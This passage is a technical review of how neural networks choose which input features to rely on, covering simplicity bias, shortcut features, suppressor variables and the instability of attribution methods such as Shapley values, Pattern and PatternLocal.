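A network that predicts new examples well must use inputs that carry information about the target, but it may ignore others that carry as much information or more. Researchers have studied this by giving networks several ways to predict the same target and testing which ones the trained networks use. Most of the networks described here predict well, unlike many in the benchmark by Passemiers and colleagues, which learned nothing.

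In this research, a *feature* is usually a property that a network has to compute from several inputs, such as the shape of an object in an image or the XOR of two bits. The experimenter often picks the target first and then generates features that agree with it to a chosen degree. Such features predict the target even though it was not generated from them.

### An easy feature can displace a better one

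Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, created images of objects with ten possible shapes, ten textures and ten colours. In some training sets, two of these properties always went together. For example, every triangle was red and every red object was a triangle. A network could then get every answer right using colour alone, shape alone or both.

To find out which property the network had learned, Hermann and Lampinen used *decoding*. They froze the trained network, recorded the outputs of one of its layers, and trained a simple linear classifier to recover the colour or shape from them. When colour and shape went together, the classifier recovered colour almost perfectly and shape much less well. In some layers it recovered shape less well than from a network with random, untrained weights. When shape and texture went together, it recovered shape better than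 texture. Untrained networks showed the same order (colour, then shape, then texture), so training favoured the properties that were already easiest to recover.

Decoding is weak evidence of use, because a layer can contain information that has no effect on the output. In their second experiment, Hermann and Lampinen therefore also tested the output. Each example had 32 bits. The first 16 carried an easy feature that a single linear layer can extract, and the other 16 carried a hard feature that requires an XOR. The hard feature matched the label in 90% of examples throughout, while the easy feature's match rate was varied from 50% to 100%. They trained a five-layer network on 256 examples, then tested it on new examples in which one feature no longer predicted the label. If accuracy stays high when the easy feature is useless, the network must be relying on the hard one.

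The network was able to learn the hard feature, since it relied on that feature when the easy one was a poor predictor. But when the easy feature matched the label 80% of the time, the network relied mainly on the easy feature, even though the hard feature matched the label more often.

The same experiment showed that decoding can be misleading. The easy feature could be decoded fairly well even when it was unrelated to the label, and so could single input bits, with about 80% accuracy. Decoding agreed better with the output tests for the hard feature, which could be decoded reliably only when the network was using it. *Representation biases* (2025) adds that features learned first tend to be more prominent inside a network, and that training on the hard feature first narrows the gap between the easy and hard features.

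### One simple feature instead of many complex ones

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) reports a more extreme version of this effect. *Simplicity bias* is the tendency of standard training to produce simple rules. Shah and colleagues measured a feature's simplicity by the number of cut-points needed to separate the classes. A linear feature needs only one, because all positive examples lie on one side of it and all negative ones on the other. In a "5-slab" feature, the values fall into five regions that alternate between the classes, so it needs four.

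In one experiment, a network with 2,000 hidden units learned from data with one linear feature and 249 more complex 5-slab features, each sufficient to predict the label perfectly. Replacing the values of all 249 complex features at once with random values from other examples did not affect how well the trained network ranked positive examples above negative ones. Doing the same to the linear feature alone made the ranking no better than chance.

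Networks were able to learn the complex features. When Shah and colleagues removed the linear feature and trained new networks on the same number of examples, those networks reached 100% accuracy.

Networks can also rely on the simple feature when it is a worse predictor. In another dataset, the linear feature allowed at most 95% accuracy, while each of the other features, with seven slabs, allowed 100%. Six network designs had accuracies between 94.0% and 94.9% on new examples, which fell to about 50% when the linear feature was randomised. Tuning the training settings did not help. Accuracy on the training examples was at least 98%, so the networks had apparently memorised most of the cases in which the linear feature failed, leaving little error to drive further learning.

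Unusually, masking the linear feature in this dataset destroys the network's accuracy, but retraining without it raises accuracy from about 95% to 100%. If importance is defined as the predictiveness lost when a feature is removed, this feature has zero importance, because the best possible predictor is perfect with or without it.

Shah and colleagues saw the same pattern in images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck. Four standard image networks used only the digit, although one of them reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone. Shah and colleagues also proved a version of the result for networks with one hidden layer, in which the weights on a 3-slab feature hardly move from their starting values. Morwani, Batra and colleagues later established the bias for such networks with a more general definition of a feature in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden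 Layer Neural Networks* (2023). Shah and colleagues conjectured that the bias is as extreme in ordinary data, but that is less certain.

### Predictivity and availability

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, described these results with two terms:

- *Predictivity* is the share of examples in which a feature agrees with the label.
- *Availability* is how easily a network can extract and use the feature.

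Predictivity is a property of the data and has an exact definition, but availability also depends on the network and has no agreed measure. Experimenters therefore vary something that should affect availability. Hermann and colleagues generated a "core" feature with a predictivity of 0.9 and a "shortcut" feature with the same predictivity or lower, and spread both across 100 inputs. They made the shortcut more available by multiplying its contribution to the inputs by factors that reached 64 or more.

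Using the shortcut can be correct, because the best possible classifier combines both features. The features had a correlation of 0.6 within each class. If the core feature's predictivity is 0.9 and the shortcut's is 0.85, for instance, the best classifier gives the core feature about two and a half times as much weight as the shortcut. Hermann and colleagues therefore measured how closely the decisions of both the network and the best classifier followed each feature, and counted only the network's excess reliance on the shortcut as bias.

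When the two features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the more available one. When that feature was amplified enough, they relied more on it even if it was less predictive. This bias grew with the number of layers and was much smaller in networks without nonlinear units. In an image version, a standard network relied on the colour of the larger of two shapes, even when the colour of the smaller one was a better predictor.

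An input's amplification depends partly on its units. Recording a column in grams instead of kilograms makes its numbers a thousand times larger without adding information, and could change which inputs a network uses unless someone rescales the inputs first.

### Parity features in simple networks and transformers

In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) compared an ordinary three-layer network with a small transformer, the kind of network behind language models. Every feature in the experiments was the *parity* of a secret half of d bits, meaning the feature is 1 if an odd number of those bits are 1. The other half are noise.

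Parity makes predictivity and availability easy to control. Flipping the feature's agreement with the label in some examples sets the predictivity, and adding bits lowers the availability, because the network has more possible halves to distinguish. If a network ignores even one of the secret bits, the others leave the parity equally likely to be odd or even, so accuracy reliably above 50% on new examples shows that the network uses all of them.

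With 8,000 training examples, both networks reliably learned a single parity feature of up to 16 bits. With 80,000 examples and the same 10,000 training steps, the ordinary network learned a 22-bit feature, but the transformer got worse. The table gives the transformer's accuracy on new examples.

| Training examples | 10 bits | 14 bits | 16 bits | 18 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 100% | 100% | 90.2% | 53.7% |
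| 8,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75.7% |
| 80,000 | 100% | 90.0% | 73.6% | 50.1% |
| New examples at every step | 78.5% | 50.0% | 50.1% | 50.0% |

The failures at 18 bits have different causes. With 2,400 examples, the transformer's training accuracy was 99.3%, so it had memorised them. With 80,000, its training accuracy was 50.6%, so it had not yet learned anything. When Paren gave it 100,000 steps instead of 10,000, it reached 100% on new examples. Whether a network uses the relevant inputs can therefore depend on training time, even with the same data and design.

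Paren then combined features. In one experiment, five weak features each matched the label 60% of the time, and one strong feature always matched it. A majority vote of the weak features would be right about 68% of the time. With 8,000 examples, both networks fitted the training data almost perfectly, but they had trouble learning to use the strong feature once it had ten or more bits. When the weak features had only two bits each, the networks had this trouble only when the strong feature had 14 bits. Drawing new examples at every training step helped the ordinary network, but the transformer often did worse.

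Another dataset had five features that became more predictive as they became less available.

| Bits | Possible secret halves | Predictivity |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 60% |
| 6 | 20 | 70% |
| 8 | 70 | 80% |
| 10 | 252 | 90% |
| 12 | 924 | 100% |

Whenever one feature was wrong, all the less predictive ones were wrong too, so voting among the features could not improve accuracy. A network must use the 10-bit or 12-bit feature to exceed 80% accuracy on new examples, and the 12-bit feature to exceed 90%. No network came close to 100%. With 8,000 examples, a small transformer did best, at about 78%, which it could have reached without either of the two most predictive features. With more data, the ordinary networks did better than the transformers.

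Networks don't always rely on the easier feature, however. Paren trained both kinds of network on just two features. One had 8 bits and a predictivity of 85%, while the other's number of bits and predictivity varied. With at least 80,000 examples, both kinds of network learned to use the better feature in every case. None of these features was linear, which may be why the results were less extreme than those of Shah and colleagues.

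The transformers did better with noisy features, and the ordinary networks did better with long ones. This difference may not be due to the designs themselves, because the transformers also had about 35 times as many weights, a lower learning rate and extra protection against memorising. Still, the results show that two networks trained on the same table can use different features.

### When the most accurate rule leaves out relevant inputs

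The networks described so far missed features that would have made them more accurate. If the inputs contain errors, even the most accurate network possible may leave out relevant inputs.

Suppose the target equals x1, except that it is reversed when x2, x3 and x4 are all 1. The four inputs are independent coin flips, and all are relevant, but each recorded bit is wrong 25% of the time. When x2, x3 and x4 are all recorded as 1, the chance that all three really are 1 is 0.75³, or 42%. Because this is less than half, the best guess is the recorded value of x1, whatever the other recorded values are. This guess is right 68.8% of the time, while applying the true rule to the recorded bits is right 67.8% of the time. On error-free inputs, the true rule would be right every time, and x1 alone would be right 87.5% of the time.

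Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Trapped by simplicity*, found that transformers trained on noisy inputs often fail to learn the true rule. They trained the transformers on bits with random errors but correct labels, then tested them on error-free bits. The transformers succeeded when the rule was a parity or a majority vote of an odd number of bits. In these cases, the true rule is also the best one for noisy inputs. But when the rule assigned a random answer to each combination of a few relevant bits, the transformers typically failed to learn it, even though their accuracy on noisy inputs was close to the best possible. Peters and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards simple rules, since the best rule for noisy inputs is often simpler than the true one.

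An experimenter who checked only the accuracy on similar noisy data would find nothing wrong with these networks.

### Networks also learn features unrelated to the label

A network can also use inputs unrelated to the target. One reason is that it may memorise a small training set, but Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Contamination*, identified another that does not depend on a shortage of data.

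In their simulation, the label is +1 or −1. *Core* features take the sign of the label, while *background* features have random values between 0 and 1 whatever the label is. All the features are independent apart from the label's effect on the core features, so the background features are irrelevant in the strict sense. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, each of which computes a weighted sum and outputs zero if the sum is negative. Training then proceeds as follows:

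1. Because of its random starting weights, each unit responds slightly more to one class than to the other.
2. Training strengthens this difference, until many units are active for almost all examples of one class and almost none of the other.
3. An inactive unit's weights do not change in response to an example. Nearly all the changes therefore come from one class, and they push the weights towards the features of its examples.
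4. Background values average above zero, so the weights on background features grow along with those on core features.

In a network without the ReLU step, every unit responds to both classes. The two classes push the background weights in opposite directions, and the pushes cancel out. Zhang and colleagues proved that, as a result, almost no background weight builds up.

The ReLU network makes almost no errors on new examples of the same kind. But when the background values shift to between −1 and 0, they lower the weighted sums, which can switch units off, and the error becomes large. The effect also appeared in simulations with other nonlinear units, other training algorithms and nonlinear rules.

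Methods that score inputs by their effect on accuracy, such as AICO, could easily miss these background features, while methods that measure changes in the output would be more likely to find them. The mechanism depends on background values with a nonzero average, so it may matter less if each input is centred on zero before training.

### Why equally accurate networks use different inputs

When two inputs carry the same information, the random starting weights can determine how much a network relies on each. A simple case is a linear model with output w_a × a + w_b × b, where a and b always equal the target. At each training step, plain gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the prediction error times that weight's input. Since a and b are equal, both weights change by the same amount. Training therefore brings their sum to 1 but leaves the difference between them at its starting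 value.

| Starting w_a | Starting w_b | Final w_a | Final w_b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Both models predict perfectly, but masking would rank input a first in one and input b first in the other. The same reasoning applies to the weights from two identical inputs into any hidden unit of a larger network. A penalty on squared weights would gradually shrink the difference between the two weights and make the network rely on both inputs equally.

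If two inputs are strongly correlated but not identical, training eventually determines how the weight is divided between them, but it will often stop before then. Progress is slow because shifting weight from one input to the other barely affects the error. In a linear model whose two inputs have equal variance and a correlation of 0.98, the difference between the weights converges 99 times more slowly than their sum.

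*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) gives a more general argument that applies to any kind of model. Suppose two inputs can be swapped without changing the process that generates the data. Rewiring any trained network so that each of these inputs connects where the other did gives a new network that is equally accurate on average, with the two inputs' importance scores swapped. So unless the original scores were equal, the two networks rank the inputs in opposite orders. If the training procedure also treats all inputs alike, it is equally likely to produce either order.

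Caraker and colleagues trained 20 networks with different random seeds on a well-known breast cancer dataset with 30 inputs, then ranked the inputs by their estimated Shapley values. Of the 435 pairs of inputs, 87% changed order in more than a tenth of the comparisons between networks. Two measurements of tumour size with a correlation of 0.98 changed order in 40% of comparisons.

The random sampling used to estimate Shapley values could explain part of this, but when Caraker and colleagues repeated the estimate 20 times for a single network, only 11% of the pairs were unstable. The different seeds also changed which patients were in the training and test sets, so the 87% does not come from starting weights alone. In a similar test with decision trees, keeping those sets fixed reduced the share of unstable pairs from 37% to 23%.

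### Why no ranking can suit every network

If equally good networks rank inputs differently, one might still hope for a single ranking that is right for all of them. Caraker and colleagues proved that this is impossible. They considered three properties:

- A ranking is *faithful* to a network if it puts input j above input k whenever j has the higher importance score in that network.
- It is *stable* if it is the same for every network.
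- It is *complete* if it puts one input above the other in every pair, with no ties.

The proof assumes that for some pair of inputs, j and k, there are two networks that disagree: j has the higher score in network A, and k in network B. It also assumes that a ranking cannot put each of the two above the other. It then takes four steps:

1. Suppose that a ranking has all three properties. Since it is complete, it puts either j or k first. Say it puts j first.
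2. Since it is stable, it also puts j first for network B.
3. Since it is faithful to network B, where k has the higher score, it must put k first.
4. This is a contradiction. If the ranking had put k first instead, network A would have produced the same contradiction.

Caraker and colleagues also checked the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. The proof holds for any importance score, so the result also applies to better attribution methods, as long as networks still disagree under them.

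Correlation between inputs makes disagreement between networks likely, but it does not appear in the proof and is not enough by itself. In the breast cancer data, two inputs with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance changed order in only 2% of comparisons between tree models. In a dataset of loans, three correlated pairs never changed order. The problem arises when inputs are both correlated and similarly important, as exact copies are. A training procedure also avoids the problem if it always produces the same network or favours one column by design.

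One option is to train many networks and average each input's scores. The average becomes more stable as the number of networks grows, and interchangeable inputs end up with the same average score. But the ranking is no longer complete, since it has ties, or faithful to any particular network. In the example above, averaging the two linear models gives a and b a weight of 0.5 each, which describes neither model. A hospital that wants to know what its own network will do when a thermometer breaks needs that network's scores, even if retraining would change them.

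Averaging can take a lot of computing when two inputs are close but not equal in importance. Caraker and colleagues calculated that getting the order right 95% of the time requires about

2.71 × σ² / Δ²

models, where Δ is the difference between the two average scores and σ is the standard deviation of that difference from one model to the next. For the two measurements of tumour size in the tree models, Δ/σ was about 0.15, which means about 120 models. With averages over 25 models, the order still changed in 30% of comparisons.

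Averaging importance scores over networks also does not detect predictive features that no network uses. Shah and colleagues combined independently trained networks and found that the combination still relied only on the simplest feature. Importance scores averaged over those networks would be very stable, but they would be close to zero for other features that predict the label perfectly.

### What a network's accuracy shows about the inputs it uses

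A trained network's accuracy can prove that it uses at least one input in a given set. A network that ignores the whole set cannot be more accurate than the best possible function that ignores it, so any network that exceeds this limit must use some of those inputs.

In simulated data, the experimenter can calculate the highest accuracy possible without a given input. Suppose the rule is ANDOR, (X1 and X2) or (X3 and X4), and the only other inputs are independent decoys. The limit without X1 is 81.25%, and by symmetry it is the same without X2, X3 or X4. A network that gets 85% of 1,000 new examples right is about three standard errors above this limit, so it almost certainly uses all four relevant inputs. But a network that uses only X3 and X4 can reach 81.25%, so the experimenter could not tell from an accuracy of 80% whether a network uses X1 or X2 at all.

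Copies make accuracy less informative. If the table also contains the opposite of X1, an accuracy of 85% shows that the network uses X1 or its opposite, but not which one. In the dataset with 249 complex features and one linear feature, each feature is sufficient by itself, so even an accuracy of 100% does not show that the network uses any particular feature.

High accuracy is also weak evidence that a network does not use decoys. If a network correctly classifies every possible example within the tested range of values, no decoy can change its answer within that range. But a decoy may still affect the size of the output, and it may change the answer when its values fall outside that range, as Zhang and colleagues' background features did.

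With real data, the highest accuracy possible without a given input is unknown. Retraining without that input gives only a lower estimate of it, because the new network may also have missed the best rule. If the original network is more accurate than the retrained one, that suggests the original uses the input, but doesn't prove it.

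## Attribution scores compared with the truth about the data

For an image, an attribution method gives each pixel a score, and these scores form an *attribution map*. With simulated data, an experimenter can compare the map with a list of the inputs that carry information about the target. A high score for an input not on the list counts as a false positive.

In the RING and XOR tests described earlier, attribution methods ranked decoys highly mainly because the networks had not learned the rule. But false positives also occur in networks that predict almost perfectly. Many of these false positives are suppressors, inputs that are unrelated to the target but help the network cancel noise. Researchers disagree about whether a high score for a suppressor is a mistake.

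### What belongs on the list, and how to score a map

Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, proposed that an input can be important only if it is statistically related to the target by itself. (XAI stands for "explainable AI", the field that develops attribution methods.) For a yes-or-no target, this means that the input's values are distributed differently in the two classes. The inputs that meet this condition are not the same as the relevant inputs. If an input is related to the target, a copy of it also meets the condition, even if the rule does not use the copy, but a suppressor does not meet it.

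Several measures penalise false positives more than omissions because a network may use only some of the listed inputs. Suppose a map covers ten pixels, two of them listed. The listed pixels have scores of 0.40 and 0.05, a suppressor has 0.35, and the other seven pixels share the remaining 0.20, with none above 0.03.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | The listed pixel scores higher in 15 of the 16 pairs of a listed and an unlisted pixel | 0.94 |
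| Precision in the top 2 | 1 of 2 | 50% |
| Precision at 90% specificity | The cut-off must exclude at least 90% of the unlisted pixels. One pixel passes, and it is listed | 100% |
| Importance mass accuracy | The listed pixels have 0.45 of a total of 1.00 | 45% |

The suppressor has more than a third of the total importance, but two of the four measures hardly reflect this. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, and precision at 90% specificity ignores the listed pixel that the cut-off excludes. Importance mass accuracy shows the false positive most directly.

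### Why an accurate model needs the suppressor

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out what attribution methods do in a problem with only two inputs. It resembles the earlier example with inputs y + d and d, except that the two inputs share only part of their noise:

x1 = y + n1 and x2 = n2

The target y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The noise terms n1 and n2 are normally distributed with standard deviations s1 and s2 and correlation c. Only x1 contains y.

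A linear model can compute x1 + w x2 and predict the sign of the result. The result equals y plus the noise n1 + w n2, and the variance of this noise is

s1² + 2 w c s1 s2 + w² s2²

This error is smallest when w = −c s1/s2, where it equals s1²(1 − c²). If the noise terms are correlated, the most accurate model must therefore give x2 a nonzero weight, even though x2 is unrelated to y. No nonlinear model could do better on these data.

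Suppose the variances are 0.8 for n1 and 0.5 for n2, and the correlation is 0.8. The best value of w is then −1.01, so the suppressor has slightly more weight than x1. A model that uses only x1 is right 86.8% of the time, compared with 96.9% for the best model with both inputs.

If the variances are 1 and 0.15 and the correlation is −0.8, the suppressor's weight is more than twice that of x1. Wilming and colleagues warn that someone could conclude from this that x2 is twice as important as x1. Part of the difference comes from the units, because an input with a small spread needs a large weight to have much effect. If both inputs are rescaled to the same spread, the suppressor's weight is always smaller than that of x1, but still not zero.

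The table shows several scores for the example with variances of 0.8 and 0.5. As in Wilming and colleagues' work, the weights are scaled so that their squares add up to 1.

| Score | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight, which is also the gradient | 0.70 | −0.71 |
| SHAP value, average size | 0.79 | 0.40 |
| Rise in squared error when the weight is set to zero | 1.02 | 0.25 |
| Rise in squared error after permutation | 1.91 | 0.51 |
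| Pattern | 0.91 | 0 |

SHAP estimates Shapley values for the output of a trained model. *Pattern* scores an input by its covariance with the model's output. The best model removes from its output everything that x2 could predict, so the output's covariance with x2 is zero.

Three other popular kinds of explanation also give a role to the suppressor, x2. LIME fits a simple linear model to a network's outputs around one example and reports its weights, which here are roughly proportional to those of the original model. Integrated gradients add up the gradient along a path from a reference point to the example, and they also give x2 a nonzero score. A *counterfactual explanation* is the smallest change to the inputs that would reverse the prediction, and here it changes both x1 and x2. FIRM, which measures how much the average output varies with an input, gives x2 a score of zero.

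Methods that examine only the model cannot identify a suppressor. A model with weights of 1 and −1 could be subtracting noise or combining two independent inputs that both carry information about the target, and only the correlations in the data distinguish the two cases. Pattern and FIRM use these correlations. Using them is not always enough, because a version of SHAP that does so still gives x2 a nonzero score.

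### Suppressors in small images

Wilming and colleagues tested a wider range of methods on simulated images of 8 × 8 pixels. Each image is a weighted sum of three parts:

- a *signal* in the upper left and lower left corners, whose sign depends on the class;
- a *distractor* in the upper left and upper right corners, whose strength is a random number unrelated to the class;
- correlated noise in all pixels.

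A classifier can measure the distractor in the upper right corner and subtract it from the upper left corner. The pixels in the upper right corner are therefore suppressors, but the list includes only the pixels that contain the signal.

For each of five signal strengths, Wilming and colleagues generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images and trained linear classifiers on 800 images from each. A linear classifier is the best possible kind for these data. Accuracy on new images was at chance without a signal and nearly perfect with the strongest signal.

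With the strongest signal, the AUROC was close to 1 for Pattern, FIRM and two extensions of Pattern to neural networks, PatternNet and PatternAttribution. SHAP did moderately well, as did layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the output into shares and passes them back through the network. LIME and two versions of permutation stayed at about 0.6. Permutation and LRP gave the upper right corner, which contains no signal, much more importance than the lower left corner, which contains signal without the distractor.

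In a harder version, only the upper left corner contained the signal, and the distractor covered all of it. This left 8 pixels on the list and 56 off it. Precision at 90% specificity fell considerably for the methods that are sensitive to suppressors.

Shuffling the pixels in the upper right corner does make a classifier's predictions worse, because the classifier needs them to clean up the upper left corner. These results therefore do not show that permutation misread the classifiers. Pattern's success is partly built into the test, because a pixel is on the list if it has a nonzero covariance with the class, and Pattern measures covariance with an output that closely follows the class. The maps that PatternNet and PatternAttribution produced for one image closely matched their average maps and hardly resembled the image, so these maps may reveal little about a particular prediction.

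### Harder images, with and without correlated backgrounds

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, extended the test to nonlinear problems. They created images of 64 × 64 pixels containing T or L shapes made of four square blocks, like Tetris pieces. The pixels of these shapes form the list. Each of the four problems has 40,000 images per type of background.

| Problem | How the classes differ | Accuracy on new images |
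|---|---|---|
| LIN | A T near the top left or an L near the bottom right, added to the background | 86.2–100% |
| MULT | The same shapes, multiplied with the background | 85.8–100% |
| RIGID | A T or an L in a random position and rotation | 88.9–100% |
| XOR | Both shapes in every image, with the same sign in one class and opposite signs in the other | 99.9–100% |

The background is independent noise, smoothed noise or a photograph. Smoothing makes neighbouring pixels similar, so a pixel just outside a shape is correlated with the noise inside the shape and can act as a suppressor.

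Clark and colleagues trained an ordinary network and a convolutional network, which is designed for images, on every problem. They also trained a linear model on LIN. They tested 16 attribution methods, using only images that all suitable models had classified correctly. Their measures included importance mass accuracy and one based on the *earth mover's distance*, which is how far the importance in a map would have to move to match the listed pixels. This second measure penalizes a false positive next to a shape less than one on the other side of the image.

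They also scored maps made without a network, such as random numbers and the output of edge-detection filters. On smoothed backgrounds, a simple edge filter beat nearly all the attribution methods on RIGID and XOR, partly because the shapes have clear outlines. The networks also needed a strong signal to learn the RIGID task, which made the shapes stand out.

In most cases, the maps were worse on smoothed noise than on independent noise. The difference was largest for importance mass accuracy on RIGID, although both kinds of network classified more than 99% of those images correctly. This fits the explanation that the networks use background pixels to cancel noise.

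No method was best everywhere. PatternNet and PatternAttribution did well on LIN and beat every other method on XOR, probably because both shapes appear in the same place in every image. They did worse on RIGID, where the shapes move. The results also depended on the network. On RIGID, the maps for the convolutional network were much better than those for the ordinary one.

### Should a suppressor get a score?

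*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) argues that an attribution method should give an input importance only if the input is related to the target, a requirement it calls the *statistical association property*. Its main argument is that people already interpret importance scores this way. If a method highlights a brain region as important to a network that predicts a disease, readers will assume that the region is related to the disease.

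Wilming and colleagues give an example of how an attribution score can mislead. Suppose a disease is equally common in men and women, but the normal level of a blood marker for it differs between the sexes. A good model subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex, so sex gets a high score. A clinician who sees the score may wrongly conclude that sex affects the risk of the disease.

Haufe and colleagues describe a similar problem in hiring. A model may give weight to an applicant's sex because sex predicts performance in the training data, or because this removes the influence of sex from another input, which makes the output less dependent on sex. A regulator would want to know which of these is happening, but a high score for sex does not show it.

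The opposing view is that an explanation of a model should include whatever the model uses. The two sides disagree partly because "changing an input" can mean changing it alone or changing it together with the other inputs. In the earlier example, a clinic weighs its patients fully dressed and subtracts the weight of their clothes. If a patient puts on a heavier coat, the scale reading and the recorded weight of the clothes rise together, and the output stays the same. If a nurse mistypes the weight of the clothes, the output is wrong. The clothes column is therefore a used input, even though what patients wear does not affect the output. Haufe and colleagues cite examples like this to question whether "using a feature" is a clear idea, but it is clear enough if one specifies which kind of change is meant.

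### True to the model or true to the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argued that the right kind of score depends on its purpose. They compared two versions of Shapley values, which differ in how they calculate the average output when only some inputs are known:

- The *interventional* version fills in the unknown inputs without regard to the known ones.
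- The *observational* version fills in values that are typical for examples with the same known inputs.

Suppose the output is x1 + 2 x2 + 3 x3, each input has mean 0 and variance 1, and all three inputs are 1 in the example being explained. The interventional values are 1, 2 and 3, whatever the correlations. Observational values split credit between correlated inputs, so if x2 and x3 have a correlation of 0.9 and x1 is independent of both, they are 1, 2.45 and 2.55.

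The observational version can assign importance to an input that the model does not use. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model on health data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years. They left out body mass index, but the method still assigned it importance because it is correlated with waist circumference and other inputs. This violates the *Dummy axiom*, which requires a score of zero for any input that never changes the output.

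In their first application, a bank deciding on loans, they trained a logistic regression to predict which borrowers on LendingClub, a lending site, would default. For each applicant, they ranked the inputs by Shapley value, set up to ten of them to their averages one after another, and recorded how far the predicted risk fell. It fell much further with the interventional ranking. This was guaranteed, because in a logistic regression an input's interventional value is exactly how much the log odds of default fall when the input moves to its average. The case still shows what an applicant needs in order to change the bank's decision. Haufe and colleagues point out that this is different from showing how to become more likely to repay the loan.

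The other application was finding genes that affect the response to a cancer drug. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated the drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. They trained a lasso, which tends to keep only one or a few genes from a correlated group. The observational ranking found more of the 40 genes at every point in the list. Sharing credit among correlated genes is useful here because a biologist wants to know about the genes rather than about one of many models that fit the data equally well.

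They got similar results by changing the model instead of the score. An elastic net, which adds a penalty on squared weights to the lasso, spreads weight among correlated genes. Its interventional values were about as good at finding the right genes. Fitting it took seconds, while preparing the observational calculation took six hours.

These cases concern correlated inputs, not suppressors. Being "true to the data" in this sense does not meet Haufe and colleagues' standard, because both versions of Shapley values give the suppressor a nonzero score in the two-input problem.

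| Approach | Ignored copy of an input that the network uses | Suppressor that the network uses |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional Shapley values | No score | Score |
| Observational Shapley values | Score | Score |
| Statistical association property | Score allowed | No score allowed |

A researcher looking for signs of a disease should treat suppressors as false positives, and Haufe and colleagues are right that most popular methods cannot rule them out. But that standard would mislead a hospital deciding which measurements to stop taking. In the two-input example, dropping the input with zero importance under that standard would lower accuracy from 96.9% to 86.8%. Haufe and colleagues accept that a developer may need to know every input a model uses, and that no single explanation can serve every purpose.

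### When no single input is related to the target

The statistical association property has its own problem when the target is the XOR of two independent coin flips. Neither flip alone is related to the target, so a method with the property would have to give both inputs a score of zero, even for a network that uses them to predict the target perfectly.

Clark and colleagues avoided this result by also counting inputs that are associated with the target "by construction". For the XOR images, their list contains all the pixels of both shapes. This list is not equivalent to the definition by Wilming and colleagues, although Clark and colleagues describe it that way. Each pixel of the T is raised in half the images of each class and lowered in the other half, so by itself it carries no information about the class.

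Wilming and colleagues recognised that the information may lie entirely in combinations of inputs, but left a definition for such cases to future work. The two-input analysis does not cover interactions either. In 2026, Haufe and colleagues still define the property for single inputs and call it necessary for all the purposes they discuss, including discovering unknown genetic factors that cause a disease through a complex interaction. If that interaction were a pure XOR, a method with the property would miss every gene involved.

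One repair is to count only the inputs in the smallest sets that carry information about the target. This excludes the suppressor in the two-input problem, because x1 is informative without it, but it includes both XOR inputs only if the coins are fair. If x1 is 1 in 90% of cases, x2 alone predicts the XOR with 90% accuracy. The smallest informative set then contains only x2 and leaves out x1, although the rule uses it.

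In fact, the data alone cannot always distinguish a suppressor from a relevant input. Consider two ways to generate a dataset:

1. The target y and the noise d are independent coin flips. The inputs are x1 = y XOR d and x2 = d. Here x2 is a suppressor, since its only use is to cancel the noise in x1.
2. The inputs x1 and x2 are independent coin flips, and the target is y = x1 XOR x2. Here x2 is relevant.

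Both processes produce the same data. The four combinations of x1 and x2 are equally common, and y is always x1 XOR x2. Any method that gives x2 a score of zero in the first case must therefore also do so in the second. Only someone who knows how the data were generated, such as someone who simulated them, can tell whether that score is right.

### Removing suppressors from explanations

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, extended Pattern to explanations of single predictions by nonlinear networks. Their method, PatternLocal, has three steps:

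1. Fit a linear model to the network's outputs around the example, as LIME does. Call its weights w.
2. Compute the output of this linear model, w · x, for the training examples, and give more weight to examples close to the one being explained.
3. Score each input by its covariance with this output, divided by the variance of the output. A penalty can be added to keep the scores stable.

They illustrated it with an XOR problem that contains a suppressor. The signals s1 and s2 and the noise d are independent, and the target is the sign of s1 × s2. The network receives x1 = s1 + d, x2 = s2 − d and x3 = d. A perfect classifier computes (x1 − x3)(x2 + x3), and its gradient is proportional to

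(s2, s1, s1 − s2)

A gradient method therefore gives x3 a score whenever s1 and s2 differ. For PatternLocal, the covariance of x3 with the linear model's output is the variance of d multiplied by w1 − w2 + w3. That sum equals s2 − s1 + (s1 − s2), which is zero, so the covariance is always zero. In a simulation with 2,500 examples, PatternLocal gave x3 almost no importance, while LIME and the gradient gave it substantial importance.

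The calculation assumes that the inputs have the same covariances near the example as in the whole dataset. This is roughly true if the neighbourhood is wide, but in a very small neighbourhood the inputs are almost uncorrelated, so the scores approach the linear model's weights and the suppressor gets a nonzero score again. The user has to choose a neighbourhood that is small enough to describe one prediction but large enough to show how the noise is correlated.

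Gjølbye and colleagues then tested PatternLocal on LIN, RIGID and XOR images from XAI-TRIS, using networks with at least 90% accuracy. On RIGID and XOR, it did clearly better than the other attribution methods, including LIME and integrated gradients. On RIGID with smoothed noise, it was no better than the edge filters and sometimes worse. They also tested it on 7,500 brain scans with artificial lesions that had no sharp edges. In the examples they show, PatternLocal matched the lesions better than LIME did, and the edge filters failed.

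These results probably overstate how well the method would work in practice. Gjølbye and colleagues tuned the settings of every method by comparing its maps with the true list on separate images. This made the comparison fair, but nobody has such a list for real data. PatternLocal also needs enough training examples near the one being explained. It assumes the same pixel means roughly the same thing in each, which is more plausible for brain scans than for everyday photographs.

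### Scoring explanations of single examples in tables

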